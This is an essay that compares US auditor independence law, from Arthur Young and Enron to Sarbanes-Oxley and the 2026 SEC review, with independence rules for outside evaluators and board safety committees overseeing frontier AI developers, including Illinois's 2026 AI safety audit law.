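# Auditor independence rules as a model for AI safety overseers

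## What auditor independence means, and who counts as an AI overseer

Auditor independence is the principle that an accountant who checks a company's financial statements should have no tie to that company that could bias the check. US law requires it for auditors of publicly traded companies, mainly through Rule 2-01, a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the markets where those companies' shares trade. Congress tightened the requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the scandals that destroyed the audit firm Arthur Andersen. The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

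Auditor independence rules govern an odd arrangement in which a company pays an outsider to judge it and strangers act on the judgment. Advanced AI creates a similar situation. Most people affected by a new AI model cannot test it themselves, so they have to rely on someone who can, and that person may take money from the company that made the model, hold shares in the company or hope to work there. Accountants and their regulators have argued for decades about which such ties are tolerable, and they have recorded their answers in detail.

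### What an audit is and why the company pays for it

A public company must file statements of what it earned, what it owns and what it owes. Its managers prepare them, and a manager whose company is about to miss its profit forecast has a reason to make the numbers look better. The audit guards against this. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court described how an independent certified public accountant examines a company's books and records to determine whether the statements follow generally accepted accounting principles, the common conventions for keeping accounts. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the statements, taken as a whole, fairly present the company's finances.

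That opinion comes in four grades. In an unqualified, or clean, opinion, the auditor accepts the company's statements without exception. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts them except for a specified problem. An adverse opinion means that the statements do not fairly present the company's position, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not learn enough to judge. The Court observed that anything short of a clean opinion could have serious consequences for a company and its shareholders, so managers care a great deal about which grade they get.

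Much of the work requires judgment. For example, a company sets aside a reserve in case the tax authorities later reject positions on its tax return, which was the item at issue in *Arthur Young*. To check the reserve, the auditor reads the company's returns against tax law, asks managers about the doubtful positions, often works through a worst case, and then estimates how much each position might cost and how likely the company is to have to pay. Two honest auditors could reach different figures. An auditor who wanted to please the client could lean towards the low end without writing anything false, and it would be very hard for an outsider to tell.

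The outsiders are shareholders, lenders and anyone thinking of buying the company's securities. They can't see the books, and they couldn't easily hire an auditor together because there may be millions of them and they change daily. So the law makes an audit a condition of access to the public markets, and the company pays for it.

Congress could have created a corps of government auditors, but it chose to use private auditors and require them to be independent. When the SEC was rewriting Rule 2-01 in 2000, some commenters argued that because Congress had accepted that clients pay their auditors, it must have accepted conflicts of interest of this general kind. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000), which explains the rewritten rule, replies that this reading would make the word "independent" in the statute meaningless. Congress had accepted one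 conflict that it could not avoid without replacing the private profession, which did not mean that it approved of any others.

This seems right, and it limits what we can expect the independence rules to do. The rules have always accepted the audit fee, which gives the auditor a stake in the client's goodwill, and they restrict the auditor's other ties to the client.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

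The *Arthur Young* case began in 1975, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) started a routine examination of the oil company Amerada Hess and found $7,830 in questionable payments from a "special disbursement account". The IRS opened a criminal investigation and ordered the company's auditor, Arthur Young & Co., to hand over its files, including its working papers on Amerada's tax reserve. Amerada told the auditor to refuse. A federal appeals court sided with Amerada on the tax reserve papers, reasoning that companies would be more candid with their auditors if the papers stayed private. It based this protection on the one American law gives to a lawyer's preparatory work.

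The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the comparison of auditors with lawyers. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, with a duty to present the client's case in the best possible light. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Court that an auditor takes on a public responsibility that goes beyond any employment relationship with the client, and owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. He called this a "public watchdog" function.

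The argument most important to independence rules is in a footnote to the opinion. Compulsory audits are meant to encourage people to invest by relieving them of the fear that the numbers are wrong. For that to work, the statements must be accurate and investors must believe they are, which depends on how they see the auditor. If investors came to regard the auditor as the client's advocate, the Court warned, "the value of the audit function itself might well be lost". Keeping the working papers secret would have encouraged that impression.

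Auditors must therefore be independent both in fact and in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if he or she is actually unbiased, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knows the facts would regard him or her as unbiased. An auditor can meet either requirement without meeting the other. An accountant with a large shareholding in the client might be scrupulously fair, and one with no ties at all might be too timid to contradict a finance director. Rules about ties will disqualify the fair shareholder and miss the timid accountant, which is a drawback of regulating by appearance.

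Several commenters in 2000 wanted the SEC to drop appearance and test only for independence in fact, because they thought "appearance" was too vague. The SEC replied that a test of fact alone would be vaguer. Objectivity is a state of mind, which nobody can observe without a confession or some way of recording the auditor's thoughts, whereas regulators can judge appearance from shareholdings, jobs and fees. The SEC also limited what counts as appearance. The test is what a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant circumstances would conclude, so a badly informed critic's suspicions do not disqualify anyone. To make this plainer, the SEC changed the verb in its draft from "perceive" to "conclude". It still conceded that the notion has an "irreducible degree of imprecision".

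### The general standard and its four questions

Paragraph (b) of Rule 2-01, in the *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* part of the SEC's regulations, turns these ideas into law. The SEC will not recognise an accountant as independent of a client if the accountant is not capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the engagement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that the accountant is not capable of it. In deciding, the SEC considers every relationship between accountant and client, including those unrelated to the filed accounts.

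This is a general standard based on whether a reasonable person would doubt the overseer's impartiality, with no list of forbidden ties. To make it more concrete, the SEC looks first to four questions in the introduction to the rule.

- Does the tie create a shared or conflicting interest between auditor and client? An auditor who owns the client's shares loses money if a bad opinion pushes the price down.
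- Does it make auditors review their own work? Suppose an accountant values one of the client's main assets in June and then audits the accounts in December. The accountant now has to decide whether the June valuation was any good.
- Does it make the auditor act as management? An audit partner who fills in for a few months as the client's finance chief takes decisions whose results the partner's firm must then examine.
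- Does it make the auditor the client's advocate? An audit firm that argues the client's side in a lawsuit has committed itself to the view that the client is right, and will find it awkward to report otherwise.

The problem in the June valuation is self-review, which means judging work that one did or helped to design. Unlike the shareholding, it need not involve money. The SEC treated bookkeeping and valuation as incompatible with auditing the same figures, however small the fee, because people are slow to find fault with their own work.

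The SEC deliberately made the four questions guidance. Its 2000 draft put them in the binding text of paragraph (b). Some commenters complained that they were too general to apply to particular cases, so the agency moved them to the introduction, where it compared their role to that of the ethical considerations in the American Bar Association's old code for lawyers. The complaint had some merit. Applied literally, the question about shared interests would disqualify every auditor in the country, since auditor and client both have an interest in the next year's fee. The questions identify where bias tends to enter, but whether a particular conflict is serious enough to disqualify an auditor remains a matter of judgment.

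### Bright-line rules, and what they leave open

Businesses dislike standards of that kind because they may learn only afterwards that they have breached one. Paragraph (c) of the rule instead lists specific investments, jobs, business relationships, services and fee arrangements that end an auditor's independence. These are bright-line rules, meaning that each forbids a specified tie whether or not it caused any bias in the case at hand. For instance, a "covered person" (someone at the audit firm close enough to the audit for the personal investment bans to apply) may not directly own even one share of the client's stock, though nobody thinks one share would corrupt an auditor.

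When opponents of these blunt rules demanded evidence that the ties on the SEC's list led to failed audits, the agency answered that this was like demanding proof that every breach of a fire code ends in a catastrophic fire. It set each limit where it judged a loss of objectivity or public trust to be "sufficiently likely". It also refused to let companies keep the ties and disclose them instead, at least for the services on its list, because the statute requires auditors to be independent and telling investors about an impairment does not remove it.

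The fire-code argument justifies acting before anyone can prove harm, but it doesn't show that any particular line is in the right place. The SEC admitted that it was relying on "informed judgment rather than mathematical certainty".

An auditor who breaks one bright-line rule normally loses independence, but one who follows them all may still not be independent. The SEC describes the list in paragraph (c) as "non-exclusive" and says that it could not have foreseen every worrying circumstance, so the general standard in paragraph (b) applies to anything outside the list. If the client's chief accountant is married to a member of the audit team, the auditor is not independent under paragraph (c). If the chief accountant is instead that team member's oldest friend, the ban on family ties does not apply, and independence depends on what a reasonable investor who knew of the friendship would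 conclude.

In *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*, Paul Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, complained of a "checklist compliance" mentality at some audit firms. He wrote that obeying the listed prohibitions is "necessary but not sufficient". His staff repeatedly saw cases in which an audit firm did little or no work beyond the audit for the company itself, but had so much business with the company's affiliates and others around it that a reasonable investor would struggle to believe the firm was impartial. The statement gives the view of SEC staff and has no legal force, though on this point it closely follows the wording of the rule.

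The general standard's practical effect is harder to judge. Munter counted four enforcement actions in the preceding decade that rested mainly on paragraph (b), all against Ernst & Young. The number may be low because firms seldom breach the general standard without also breaking a bright-line rule, or because a breach of such an open standard is hard to prove.

Some regulators and accountants would have preferred principles without the list. While the SEC was working on its rules in 2000, the International Federation of Accountants was consulting on a principles-based framework, and European accountants urged the SEC to take the same approach because principles adapt better to new situations. The SEC kept both the principles and the list. Any new kind of overseer raises the same choice, since a regulator can only ban specific ties that it already knows to be dangerous.

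### Two kinds of AI overseer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two kinds of people, in quite different positions, might check such a company's safety work.

An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Like an audit firm, it looks at evidence the public can't see and reaches a conclusion that others may rely on. All four of the SEC's questions apply fairly easily. For example, one can ask whether an evaluator holds the developer's shares, or whether it is testing a safeguard it helped to build. A variant is the embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with continuing access. They should see more than a visitor would, but they are also more at risk of acting as management, because they work every day alongside the people whose work they are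 judging.

A safety committee is a committee of the developer's board of directors that oversees safety and may have the power to delay a release. Its members are most like the members of an audit committee, the board committee that appoints, pays and supervises the auditor but does not perform the audit. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), which put the Sarbanes-Oxley provisions into effect, described the audit committee's job as insulating the auditor from pressure by management and required the committee to approve in advance any service the auditor provides to the company.

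American law separates auditors from members of the audit committee, who are directors. Under the SEC's rule, no current partner or professional employee of the audit firm may sit on the client's board, and serving as a director counts as a management function. Any director would therefore fail the auditor's independence test, so audit committee members have their own. Likewise, the list written for auditors cannot apply unchanged to members of a safety committee. If the committee can hold back a model, its members also have a power that auditors lack, since an auditor can refuse a clean opinion but does not decide what the company sells.

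Both roles also need a substitute for the reasonable investor. In an audit, the people who rely on the opinion are largely the people who lose money if it is wrong. An unsafe AI model could hurt people who own no shares in the developer, while the developer's shareholders might prefer an early release. The person whose doubts count would therefore have to be a reasonable outsider, not necessarily an investor, who knows the facts and whose interests include staying safe.

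"AI overseer" here means a person or organisation serving as an outside evaluator or a safety committee member. The question is which ties to a frontier developer should disqualify each kind of overseer, and whether each tie calls for a bright-line rule or the judgment of a reasonable outsider.

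## Why the rules tightened before and after Arthur Andersen's collapse

The SEC rewrote its auditor independence rule, Rule 2-01, in 2000 after a hard fight with the large audit firms over their consulting work. Several of the remedies that Congress enacted in 2002 had come up in that fight. Accounts of the modern rules usually start later, with Enron, the Houston energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001.

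### The fight over consulting in 2000

The SEC reported that the five biggest audit firms earned more than $15 billion in the United States from consulting and similar services in 1999. This was roughly half of their revenue, up from 13% in 1981. Between 1993 and 1999, income from these services grew by 26% a year, while audit income grew by 9%. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, had published a practice guide, *Make Audits Pay*, on how to turn audits into consulting sales. The guide described the business adviser as "a client advocate", a role the Supreme Court had said in 1984 that auditors must not play.

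In June 2000 the SEC proposed to stop auditors selling certain services to the companies they audited. These included designing a client's financial computer systems and doing its internal audit, a company's own continuing check on its controls. The SEC received nearly 3,000 comment letters and held four days of hearings. The footnotes to the rule in the Federal Register (2000) describe some of the responses. CalPERS and TIAA-CREF, two of the largest pension investors in the country, wanted the SEC to go further and ban all non-audit services to audit clients. The AICPA and the audit firm KPMG opposed any rule. The AICPA also sent its members a form letter urging them to object, but some wrote to the SEC to say they disagreed with it.

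Arthur Andersen was among the opponents. It had just lost its lucrative sister firm, Andersen Consulting, in an arbitration and was building a new consulting business, so it had more to lose than Ernst & Young, which had already sold its consulting arm. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt later wrote that members of Congress had threatened the agency's funding over the proposal.

One decent argument from the firms was that the stakes were smaller than they looked, because most consulting revenue came from companies the firm did not audit. Consulting for public audit clients made up only about 10% of the big firms' revenue, and almost three-quarters of those clients bought no consulting from their auditor in 1999. The SEC responded that the share of public audit clients paying their auditor more for consulting than for the audit was rising. It was 4.6% in 1999 and had never passed 1.5% before 1997.

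A firm-wide average is probably the wrong figure to use. The SEC cited research suggesting that the partner in charge of an audit and that partner's office can gain more by giving way to a client than they stand to lose. If the audit goes wrong, all the firm's partners share the damage to its reputation, while the income from the client goes mostly to one office. A partner can therefore have strong reasons to keep a client happy even when the firm has strong reasons to protect its reputation.

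The firms also argued that consulting improved audits because the auditor learned more about the business. The O'Malley Panel, which studied audit effectiveness, gave this some support. It found that where auditors had also sold other services, those services had helped the audit in about a quarter of cases. The SEC replied that the argument would justify any service, even bookkeeping, since an auditor who kept the client's books would know the client best of all. It also doubted that consultants passed on what they learned to auditors. The general counsel of Andersen Consulting had testified that there was "no meaningful crossover of personnel" between the two groups.

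The chief executive of one accounting firm suggested that the SEC wait until there had been "a train wreck or a stockmarket crash", and the SEC answered that its job was to prevent the train wreck.

The SEC described the rule it adopted in November 2000 as "significantly less restrictive" than the one it had proposed. The rule covered nine services, and for most of them it largely repeated restrictions already in the profession's own literature. Auditors could still design a client's financial systems if the client's managers took responsibility for the result, and do up to 40% of a large client's internal audit work on financial matters. Companies would have to publish what they paid their auditor for the audit and for other services, so that investors could judge the proportions themselves. For internal audit and valuation work, the SEC let the older, looser standards apply until August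 5, 2002.

### What the SEC relaxed at the same time

The same rulemaking in 2000 also relaxed other restrictions. Until then, the SEC had treated shares held by any partner in an audit firm, or by the partner's close family, as if the auditor held them. A partner in Seattle who had never met anyone working on a Miami audit could compromise it because her husband owned the client's stock through his retirement plan. Firms had grown to thousands of partners, and more partners had spouses with careers of their own.

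The SEC therefore narrowed the investment bans mostly to the firm itself, the people close enough to an audit to influence it, and those people's immediate families. It also reduced the number of relatives and former colleagues whose jobs at a client would compromise the auditor's independence, and it excused some accidental breaches by firms that had good internal controls and fixed the problem promptly. The large firms, including Andersen, generally supported the narrower bans. Two retired chairmen, J. Michael Cook of Deloitte & Touche and Ray Groves of Ernst & Young, would have preferred to bar every partner from owning shares in any client.

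The SEC said it loosened the shareholding rules because they went further than investors needed, and it did not claim that the change would make auditors more independent. This looks like a sensible trade, because the agency gave up rules about people with no influence over an audit and focused its political effort on consulting, where it thought the bias was. As a result, the shareholding rules were looser when Enron collapsed than they had been two years before, but hardly anyone has blamed the collapse on that.

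### Waste Management and Enron

Andersen's record was poor before Enron. In June 2001 the SEC settled a case against the firm over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company. Waste Management had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion between 1992 and 1996, partly by exaggerating how long its trucks would last and how much they would sell for. Andersen paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

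Those findings are damaging because Andersen's auditors had noticed the errors. They worked out the size of many and asked the company to correct its accounts. The company refused, and Andersen gave clean opinions anyway. After the 1993 audit, Andersen's partners and the company's management agreed on a plan to write off the old errors over as long as ten years, but the company didn't follow even that.

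The SEC's order also described the ties between Andersen and Waste Management. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in Waste Management's history as a public company had come from Andersen. The company had capped Andersen's audit fee at its headquarters but let the firm earn more through "special work". From 1991 to 1997, Andersen billed the headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services. The partner in charge of the audit was also responsible for marketing Andersen's other services to clients of its Chicago office.

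Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships and other legal entities that it claimed were separate. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these entities. In November 2001 Enron admitted that several of them should have been included in its accounts, and cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2, just under a year after the SEC's rule appeared in the Federal Register.

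Thanks to that rule, the public already knew what Enron paid its auditor. In its proxy statement of spring 2001, the document sent to shareholders before their annual vote, Enron reported paying Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other services. The second figure is often quoted as consulting, which is a little unfair to Andersen. Joseph Berardino, the firm's chief executive, told Congress that a good part of it paid for tax and audit-related work. But the fees do not capture everything that worried people about the relationship:

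- Andersen had taken over Enron's internal audit in the 1990s and hired many of the staff who did it. It was then relying, as external auditor, on checks that it carried out itself.
- A committee of Enron's board, chaired by the law school dean William Powers, reported in February 2002 that Andersen had billed $5.7 million on top of its audit fees for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals. These were among the transactions that brought the company down, and Andersen had to audit how Enron accounted for them.
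- Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had worked at Andersen. So had Jeffrey McMahon, its treasurer.

In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email that congressional investigators later published, they discussed how aggressive Enron's accounting was and that its fees might reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep it. The following month Andersen stopped Carl Bass from advising on Enron. Bass was one of the firm's specialists who ruled on difficult accounting questions, and he had objected to the treatment of some of the partnership deals. Enron's managers had complained about him. Unlike most of the big firms, Andersen let the partner on an audit overrule these specialists.

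### The shredding and the trial

Andersen collapsed because it destroyed Enron documents, an offense that legally had little to do with independence. The Supreme Court described the events in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). By October 9, 2001, Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer at Andersen, had noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". Three days later she suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's document policy, under which staff were to discard papers that did not belong in the final audit file. The SEC wrote to Enron on October 17. David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron audit, told his team to follow the policy. They kept shredding paper and deleting files until an SEC subpoena arrived on November 8, and his secretary wrote "No more shredding" the next day.

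The government charged the whole firm in March 2002 with persuading its staff to withhold documents from an official proceeding. A Houston jury convicted it in June. Clients had begun leaving well before the verdict because few boards wanted their accounts signed by a firm under indictment. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August.

Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm honestly believed its conduct was lawful, but the justices held that the crime required some consciousness of wrongdoing. The judge had also failed to require a link between the shredding and any particular proceeding that Andersen could foresee. The ruling came too late to save the firm. Because the case was about the shredding and neither court had tried the audits, the reversal didn't clear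 Andersen's audits, and the original conviction didn't show that consulting fees had corrupted the firm.

### How Congress answered

Even after Enron, Congress might have passed a much weaker law. The House approved a fairly mild bill in April 2002, and a tougher one by Senator Paul Sarbanes faced strong opposition until late June, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. Andersen had audited WorldCom too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed the Senate by 99 votes to 0 and the House by 423 to 3, and President Bush signed it on July 30, six days before the SEC's own limits on internal audit work were due to take full effect.

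Sections 201 to 206 of the Act deal with auditor independence, and section 301 deals with audit committees. Section 205 only adjusts the wording of older laws. The other sections correspond to things that had gone wrong at Enron, some much more closely than others.

| What went wrong at Enron | What Sarbanes-Oxley requires | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen sold Enron internal audit and other services | Section 201 bans a list of services; section 202 makes the audit committee approve the rest in advance | Partly. Andersen would have lost the internal audit work but could still have sold tax services and earned $25 million from the audit |
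| Duncan had led the audit since 1997 | Section 203 limits the lead partner to five years in a row | No. He was in his fifth year |
| Andersen partners discussed Enron's aggressive accounting among themselves | Section 204 makes auditors report critical accounting policies, and alternatives discussed with managers, to the audit committee | Doubtful. The committee had already heard that the accounting was risky |
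| Former Andersen staff ran Enron's accounting | Section 206 makes some audit staff wait a year before the client can give them a top finance job and keep its auditor | No. Causey had joined Enron about ten years earlier |
| Andersen answered in practice to Enron's managers | Section 301 gives an independent audit committee the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Only with a more forceful committee |

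The entry on section 204 rests on a Senate investigation of Enron's board. The investigation found that Duncan had told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high risk and pushed the limits. The committee's chairman was a professor of accounting and former dean of Stanford's business school, so he presumably understood Duncan. The committee did not challenge the accounting or ask for a second opinion. More information and power could have helped such a committee, but only if its members used them.

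The one-year wait in section 206 looks more like a response to the Waste Management case. Even there, the steady movement of Andersen people into the finance department stood out, and a year's delay would have slowed it without stopping it.

The independence sections don't address two of the worst episodes, Andersen's removal of Bass and the shredding. Congress left removals like Bass's to the new PCAOB, which sets standards for how audit firms control the quality of their work. Congress dealt with the shredding by making it a new crime for anyone to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation.

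The SEC then had to write the detailed rules. Its January 2003 release follows the Act closely on services, audit committee approval, the one-year wait and reporting. It adds a seven-year limit for some partners with a smaller part in the audit. It also adds a rule, absent from the Act, that an auditor loses independence if an audit partner's pay depends on selling the client other services. This rule is a better response to the marketing partner at Waste Management than anything Congress passed, and it deals directly with the mismatch between partner and firm that the SEC had described in 2000.

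Few of these ideas were new. Congress had considered limiting auditors' other services in the 1970s, and the chairman of the profession's own oversight board warned in 1979 about "uncontrolled expansion" of consulting for audit clients. In August 2000, the O'Malley Panel recommended that audit committees approve larger non-audit services in advance, a narrower version of what section 202 later required. The profession already rotated the lead partner on public company audits every seven years. Enron and WorldCom mostly supplied the votes for remedies that reformers already had, which helps explain why those remedies fit the Enron case so loosely.

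### Did lost independence cause the failure?

A good deal of evidence supports the usual lesson that Andersen went easy on Enron because it wanted Enron's fees. Partners discussed the accounting risk and the future fees at the same meeting and decided to keep the client. After Enron complained about the specialist who objected, the firm sidelined him. It had also advised on deals that it later had to judge. The pattern was at least as clear at Waste Management, where the auditors had found and measured the errors. More skill or better accounting rules would have made little difference there, because the auditors already knew the accounts were wrong.

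Andersen's auditors could have lost their objectivity without taking anything like a bribe. At the SEC's hearings in 2000, researchers described "self-serving bias", the tendency of people with a stake in a judgment to sincerely reach the answer that suits them. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but most of the career of David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron audit, depended on the account.

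The rival explanation is that Enron exploited bad rules and nobody was enforcing the good ones. Under the accounting conventions of the time, a company could keep an entity off its books if an outside investor contributed capital worth as little as 3% of the entity's assets and met certain other conditions. Enron built its structures around that threshold. Even an auditor with no ties to Enron would have found it hard to refuse an arrangement that met the test. Berardino told Congress that Enron had also withheld information showing that Chewco failed it. The fees Enron paid its auditor were not unusual either. When companies first published their auditors' fees in 2001, many large ones reported paying considerably more for other services than for the audit, and most of them did not collapse.

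Enforcement was weak too. John Coffee, a law professor, testified in 2000 that Congress and the courts had made auditors much harder to sue since 1994. Investors could no longer bring private suits against an auditor for aiding a fraud, and an auditor who lost a case would usually owe only a share of the damages. In Coffee's view, auditors had more to gain from pleasing managers and much less to fear from being caught. Regulators did little more to deter auditors. The $7 million penalty over Waste Management was trivial for a firm of Andersen's size, and a Senate committee found that the SEC had not fully reviewed an Enron annual report since the one for 1997. The profession's main check was peer review, in which one big firm inspected another. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a passing report at the start of January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt.

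Bad accounting rules are a less convincing explanation than weak enforcement. Some of Enron's errors broke basic rules. For example, it issued shares to its own entities in exchange for promises to pay and recorded those promises as assets, which inflated shareholders' equity by $1 billion. Any competent auditor should have objected. Weak enforcement, by contrast, is easy to reconcile with lost independence, because an auditor deciding whether to give way weighs the value of the client's goodwill against the chance of punishment. By 2001, that goodwill had become more valuable and punishment less likely.

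Andersen probably lacked independence in fact, and almost certainly did at Waste Management, but the ties that the law now bans may not have been the reason. Andersen earned $25 million from the Enron audit alone, and a partner might well give in to the client to keep that fee. The independence rules have never limited the audit fee, so it is possible that a lack of independence caused the failure and that the 2003 rules would not have prevented it.

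Standards are a bigger worry for AI overseers than they were for auditors. Andersen could at least be shown to have broken accounting principles. People agree much less about what a test must show before a frontier model counts as safe to release, so an evaluator that favoured its client would be harder to catch, and an unbiased one would have less to cite when a developer disagreed. Independence rules could remove some of the reasons to favour a client, but they can't establish what a test must show.

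### Loosening the rules, from 2020 to 2026

Since 2003, most of the pressure has been to relax the rules. The SEC amended Rule 2-01 in October 2020. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Updating Auditor Independence Framework* summarises the proposal that the amendments broadly followed. Some of the changes removed minor absurdities. An old student loan or a small consumer debt no longer compromises an auditor's independence from the bank that lent the money. When a US company files with the SEC for the first time, its auditor now needs to have met the SEC's independence rules for a shorter period beforehand. If a client's merger gives its auditor a forbidden tie, the auditor now has some time to end it.

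The change to the treatment of affiliates was more significant. When an investment fund controls several companies, the auditor of one used to have to be independent of all the others. Since 2020, the auditor normally has to be independent of a sister company only if both that company and the audited one are material to the fund. Two of the five commissioners, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, voted against the amendments. They objected that audit firms would have more discretion to judge their own independence, with too little monitoring of how they used it. The PCAOB then changed its rules to match, and the SEC's *Comments on PCAOB Rulemaking* (2020) lists letters on the change from three of the four largest audit firms, CalPERS and the Consumer Federation of America. Munter's 2022 complaint about audit firms' business with affiliates gave some support to Lee and Crenshaw's objection.

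In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said his staff would review the independence rules again because private equity funds were buying into audit firms and because companies and auditors were using AI, according to Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Unveils Ambitious Agenda for Audit Oversight, Standard Setting*. The SEC had described a similar problem with ownership in 2000, when accounting firms sold everything except their audit practice to a financial company, which then employed the staff and leased them back to a "shell" audit firm. In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ask the PCAOB to attend to independence under private equity ownership, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

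Hohl also thinks the PCAOB should consider giving up its separate independence rules, which it took over from the profession as a temporary measure more than twenty years ago. "They don't need their own rules", he said at a conference in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). In the argument that followed, supporters expected companies to have more choice of auditor, while critics feared weaker safeguards, according to Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated*. Later that month, the SEC proposed excusing most listed companies from another Enron-era requirement, an outside audit of their internal controls, Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reported. The proposal did little to reassure the critics, though it would not change Rule 2-01.

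SEC Chief Accountant Hohl denied in June that there was any plan to weaken the rules, saying "nothing could be further from the truth" (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). He said one company's audit committee had told him that independence restrictions left it with no choice of auditor, and he argued that choice protects investors too. The complaint is plausible because large multinational companies need one of the few firms big enough to audit them, and each of those firms may already be selling the company services that its auditor isn't allowed to provide. Andersen's collapse made this worse by reducing the number of big firms from five to four.

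The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) summarises the order of work that Hohl set out in July. The SEC's staff will first update their published answers to common questions, then work with the PCAOB to bring its independence rules into line. The SEC might reopen its own rules only after that, and Hohl said it would not propose a new rule before 2027.

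## Independence rules for outside AI evaluators today

While the SEC reviews its independence rules for company auditors, two states have started writing similar rules for outside evaluators of AI. Illinois passed one law in 2026 and California passed two. The earliest of their independence requirements take effect in 2028. Until then, an evaluator's independence depends on its contracts, its own policies and any voluntary standard it has chosen to follow.

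### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois is the first of the three to require these developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

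The duty applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. It begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first crosses those thresholds, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to issue a transparency report with each new model. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. The developer writes the framework, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any "material deviations". Those terms leave a lot to the auditor's judgment, much as Amerada's tax reserve did, and an auditor hoping for next year's contract could interpret them in the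 developer's favor.

Section 10(d) contains the independence terms. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The developer also may not retain an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". This bars an evaluator from holding the developer's shares and a developer from owning part of its evaluator. In simple cases, this is a bright-line rule much like the SEC's.

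However, the legislature did not define "financial interest", which leaves the harder cases unclear, including those involving the evaluator's staff. The ban applies to the "third party" that the developer retains, which will normally be a firm. Suppose a researcher at that firm owns $2 million of the developer's stock from an old job. If the firm itself has no stake in the developer, the ban arguably doesn't apply. Under Rule 2-01, the firm would not be independent if anyone working on the audit owned even one share. Illinois instead requires the audit report to name the people who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

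Parent companies raise a similar problem. The Act defines "affiliate" and uses the term in calculating a developer's revenue, but the ban on financial interests mentions only the developer and the auditor. An evaluator with shares in a developer's parent could claim that it has no interest in the developer itself. A court might well reject that claim, but the legislature could have settled the question by adding the word "affiliate" to the ban.

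The most important gap is consulting. Auditors normally use "financial interest" to mean something like shares or debt, and treat fees for other services as a separate issue. If Illinois courts read the phrase that way, an evaluator could help a developer write its safety framework, earn millions for the advice, and then audit whether the developer followed it. Nothing else in section 10(d) forbids this. The consulting work might not appear in the audit report, because the report must describe the evaluator's procedures for managing conflicts but list actual conflicts only for individual staff.

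Section 10(d) also contains no cooling-off period, rotation rule or express general standard of independence. A general standard may be implied, because the Act calls for an "independent audit" and says that auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a term of art, and those standards require an auditor to be independent. But it seems a stretch to read the phrase as importing much of the accountants' approach to independence, because the standards concern financial statements, and legislators who thought they were importing a whole set of independence rules would have had little need to write a small set of their own.

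### How Illinois would enforce its rules

The Act penalizes only developers, so an evaluator that hides a tie to its client faces no penalty under it. The evaluator's employees also lack the Act's whistleblower protections, which cover only people who work for the developer. A developer that fails to have the required audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

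Publicity may be more effective than the fines. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. A researcher's shareholding would seldom qualify for redaction, so journalists and rival evaluators should be able to read about it. Still, disclosure is Illinois's only safeguard against most staff conflicts, and in 2000 the SEC refused to accept disclosure as a substitute for independence.

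The state agency can't easily fix these gaps because the Illinois General Assembly gave it no express power to write independence rules for auditors. From 2029, though, it can suggest changes to the Act in a yearly report.

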